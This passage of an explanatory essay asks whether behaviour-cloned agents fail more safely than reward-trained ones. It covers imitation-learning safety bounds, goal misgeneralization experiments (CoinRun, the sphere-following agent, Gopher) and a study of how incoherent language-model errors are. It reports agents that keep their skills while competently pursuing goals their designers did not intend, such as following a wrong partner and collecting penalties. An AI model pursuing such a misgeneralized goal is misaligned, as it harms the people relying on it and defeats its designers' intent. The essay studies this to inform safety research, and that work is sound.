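where A is the number of possible actions and w is the probability that the imitator gave the expert's true rule at the start. The restaurant example has 17 actions and α = 10⁻¹⁴, and if all the rules start out equally likely, w is about 1 in 531,000. That makes t²s about 2 × 10⁵⁹. The limit then drops below 100% only if p is smaller than e to the power of −6 × 10¹⁹, a number with more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The imitator's good record with its clients is therefore a result of the simulation and not something the theorem guarantees.

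A larger α would tighten the limit but make the imitator more likely to discard the true rule. The chance of ever discarding it is at most α/w, or about 5 in a billion here, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens if it is discarded. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. They also assume that the true rule is on the list, and they accept that this is often unrealistic for a human expert.

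The expert must also be available at every step, which is reasonable for restaurant recommendations but not for a car that makes 20 decisions a second. Even when the expert is always available, the imitator is only as safe as the expert, since the theorem doesn't cover accidents that the expert would often have.

### Competence at the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an agent can fail in new situations. In a *capability generalization failure*, the agent no longer does anything sensible, and the only risk is an accident due to incompetence. In *goal misgeneralization*, it keeps its skills but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. They argue that the second failure may be more dangerous, because a skilled agent can reach arbitrarily bad states.

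They make this argument about agents trained by reinforcement learning. It favors imitation only if clones lose their skill outside the demonstrations while reward-trained agents keep theirs. There is some reason to believe this, since a reward-trained agent has practiced in the states its own mistakes lead to. But it practiced only in the training environment, and a new environment may be unfamiliar to both kinds of agent.

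Langosco and colleagues' main experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skillfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. They then made the wall at the end passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

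In a second game, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When later offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. After training in mazes with few keys, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

Reward-trained agents can also lose their skill. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent without varied enough training tends to memorize sequences of actions, which stop working when conditions change. Shah and colleagues show both this failure and the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal in a single agent. It earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and during training it often had a partner, a program that knew the order. The agent wrongly learned that its goal was to imitate the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside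 down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skillfully followed that partner around every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its score. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the skilled failure was worse in this case.

This agent failed in both ways after the same training, so the way an agent was trained doesn't determine how it will fail. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

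### Errors that don't repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models fail consistently, as an agent with a wrong goal would. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

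Suppose a model repeatedly tries to fix a program, and its code passes a test 90% of the time. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.9. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the error-incoherence is 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 90%. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. High incoherence here means that another attempt would probably succeed, so it is not bad in itself.

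The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. They tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, but that trend was noisy.

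In one direct test of cloning, researchers trained networks of different sizes to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let each network continue from its own predictions. Incoherence rose with each step. Bias and variance were both lower in larger networks, but bias fell much faster with size. Smaller networks eventually could no longer follow the path and stagnated, and their variance fell.

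Incoherence therefore doesn't measure harm. A clone that stalls the same way every time, like the car that never restarts at a traffic light, has high bias and little variance, so its failure counts as coherent even if it hurts nobody. A clone that swerves in a different direction on each run counts as incoherent, but it may hit something every time.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training rewarded roughly the right things. They worry that when training rewards the wrong things, consistent error will dominate as models improve.

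They also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

### Whether clones fail more safely

One weakness of the argument that clones fail more safely is that it assumes incompetence is harmless. Langosco and colleagues themselves mention the risk of accidents, and Agia and colleagues want to detect erratic failures quickly because those are the ones that can break things. A single random swerve by a heavy vehicle at speed can cause a crash.

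The other is the assumption that clones become incompetent. Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model trained without reinforcement learning. They gave it ten examples of conversations in which a program asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before giving the right answer. It could still do the arithmetic but had learned to always ask a question first. The cloned car that brakes only when its brake light is on is more dangerous, because it may stay perfectly in its lane while driving towards a pedestrian.

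A clone that generalizes better can fail by competently following a wrong rule. Methods that help a clone recover from its own mistakes, such as DAgger, reduce stalls and crashes caused by drift, but they don't necessarily correct a wrong rule that fits all the expert's labels.

None of the papers by Langosco et al., Shah et al. and Hägele et al. compares a clone and a reward-trained agent that were trained on the same task and then exposed to the same change. Researchers could run this test in CoinRun by recording the reward-trained agent's successful runs, training a clone on them, moving the coin, and counting how many of each agent's runs end at the coin, in a stall, in death or at the far wall. Every recording would show a run to the right that ends at a coin, so the demonstrations would be as ambiguous as the rewards were. A clone good enough to handle new levels might well run past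 the coin too.
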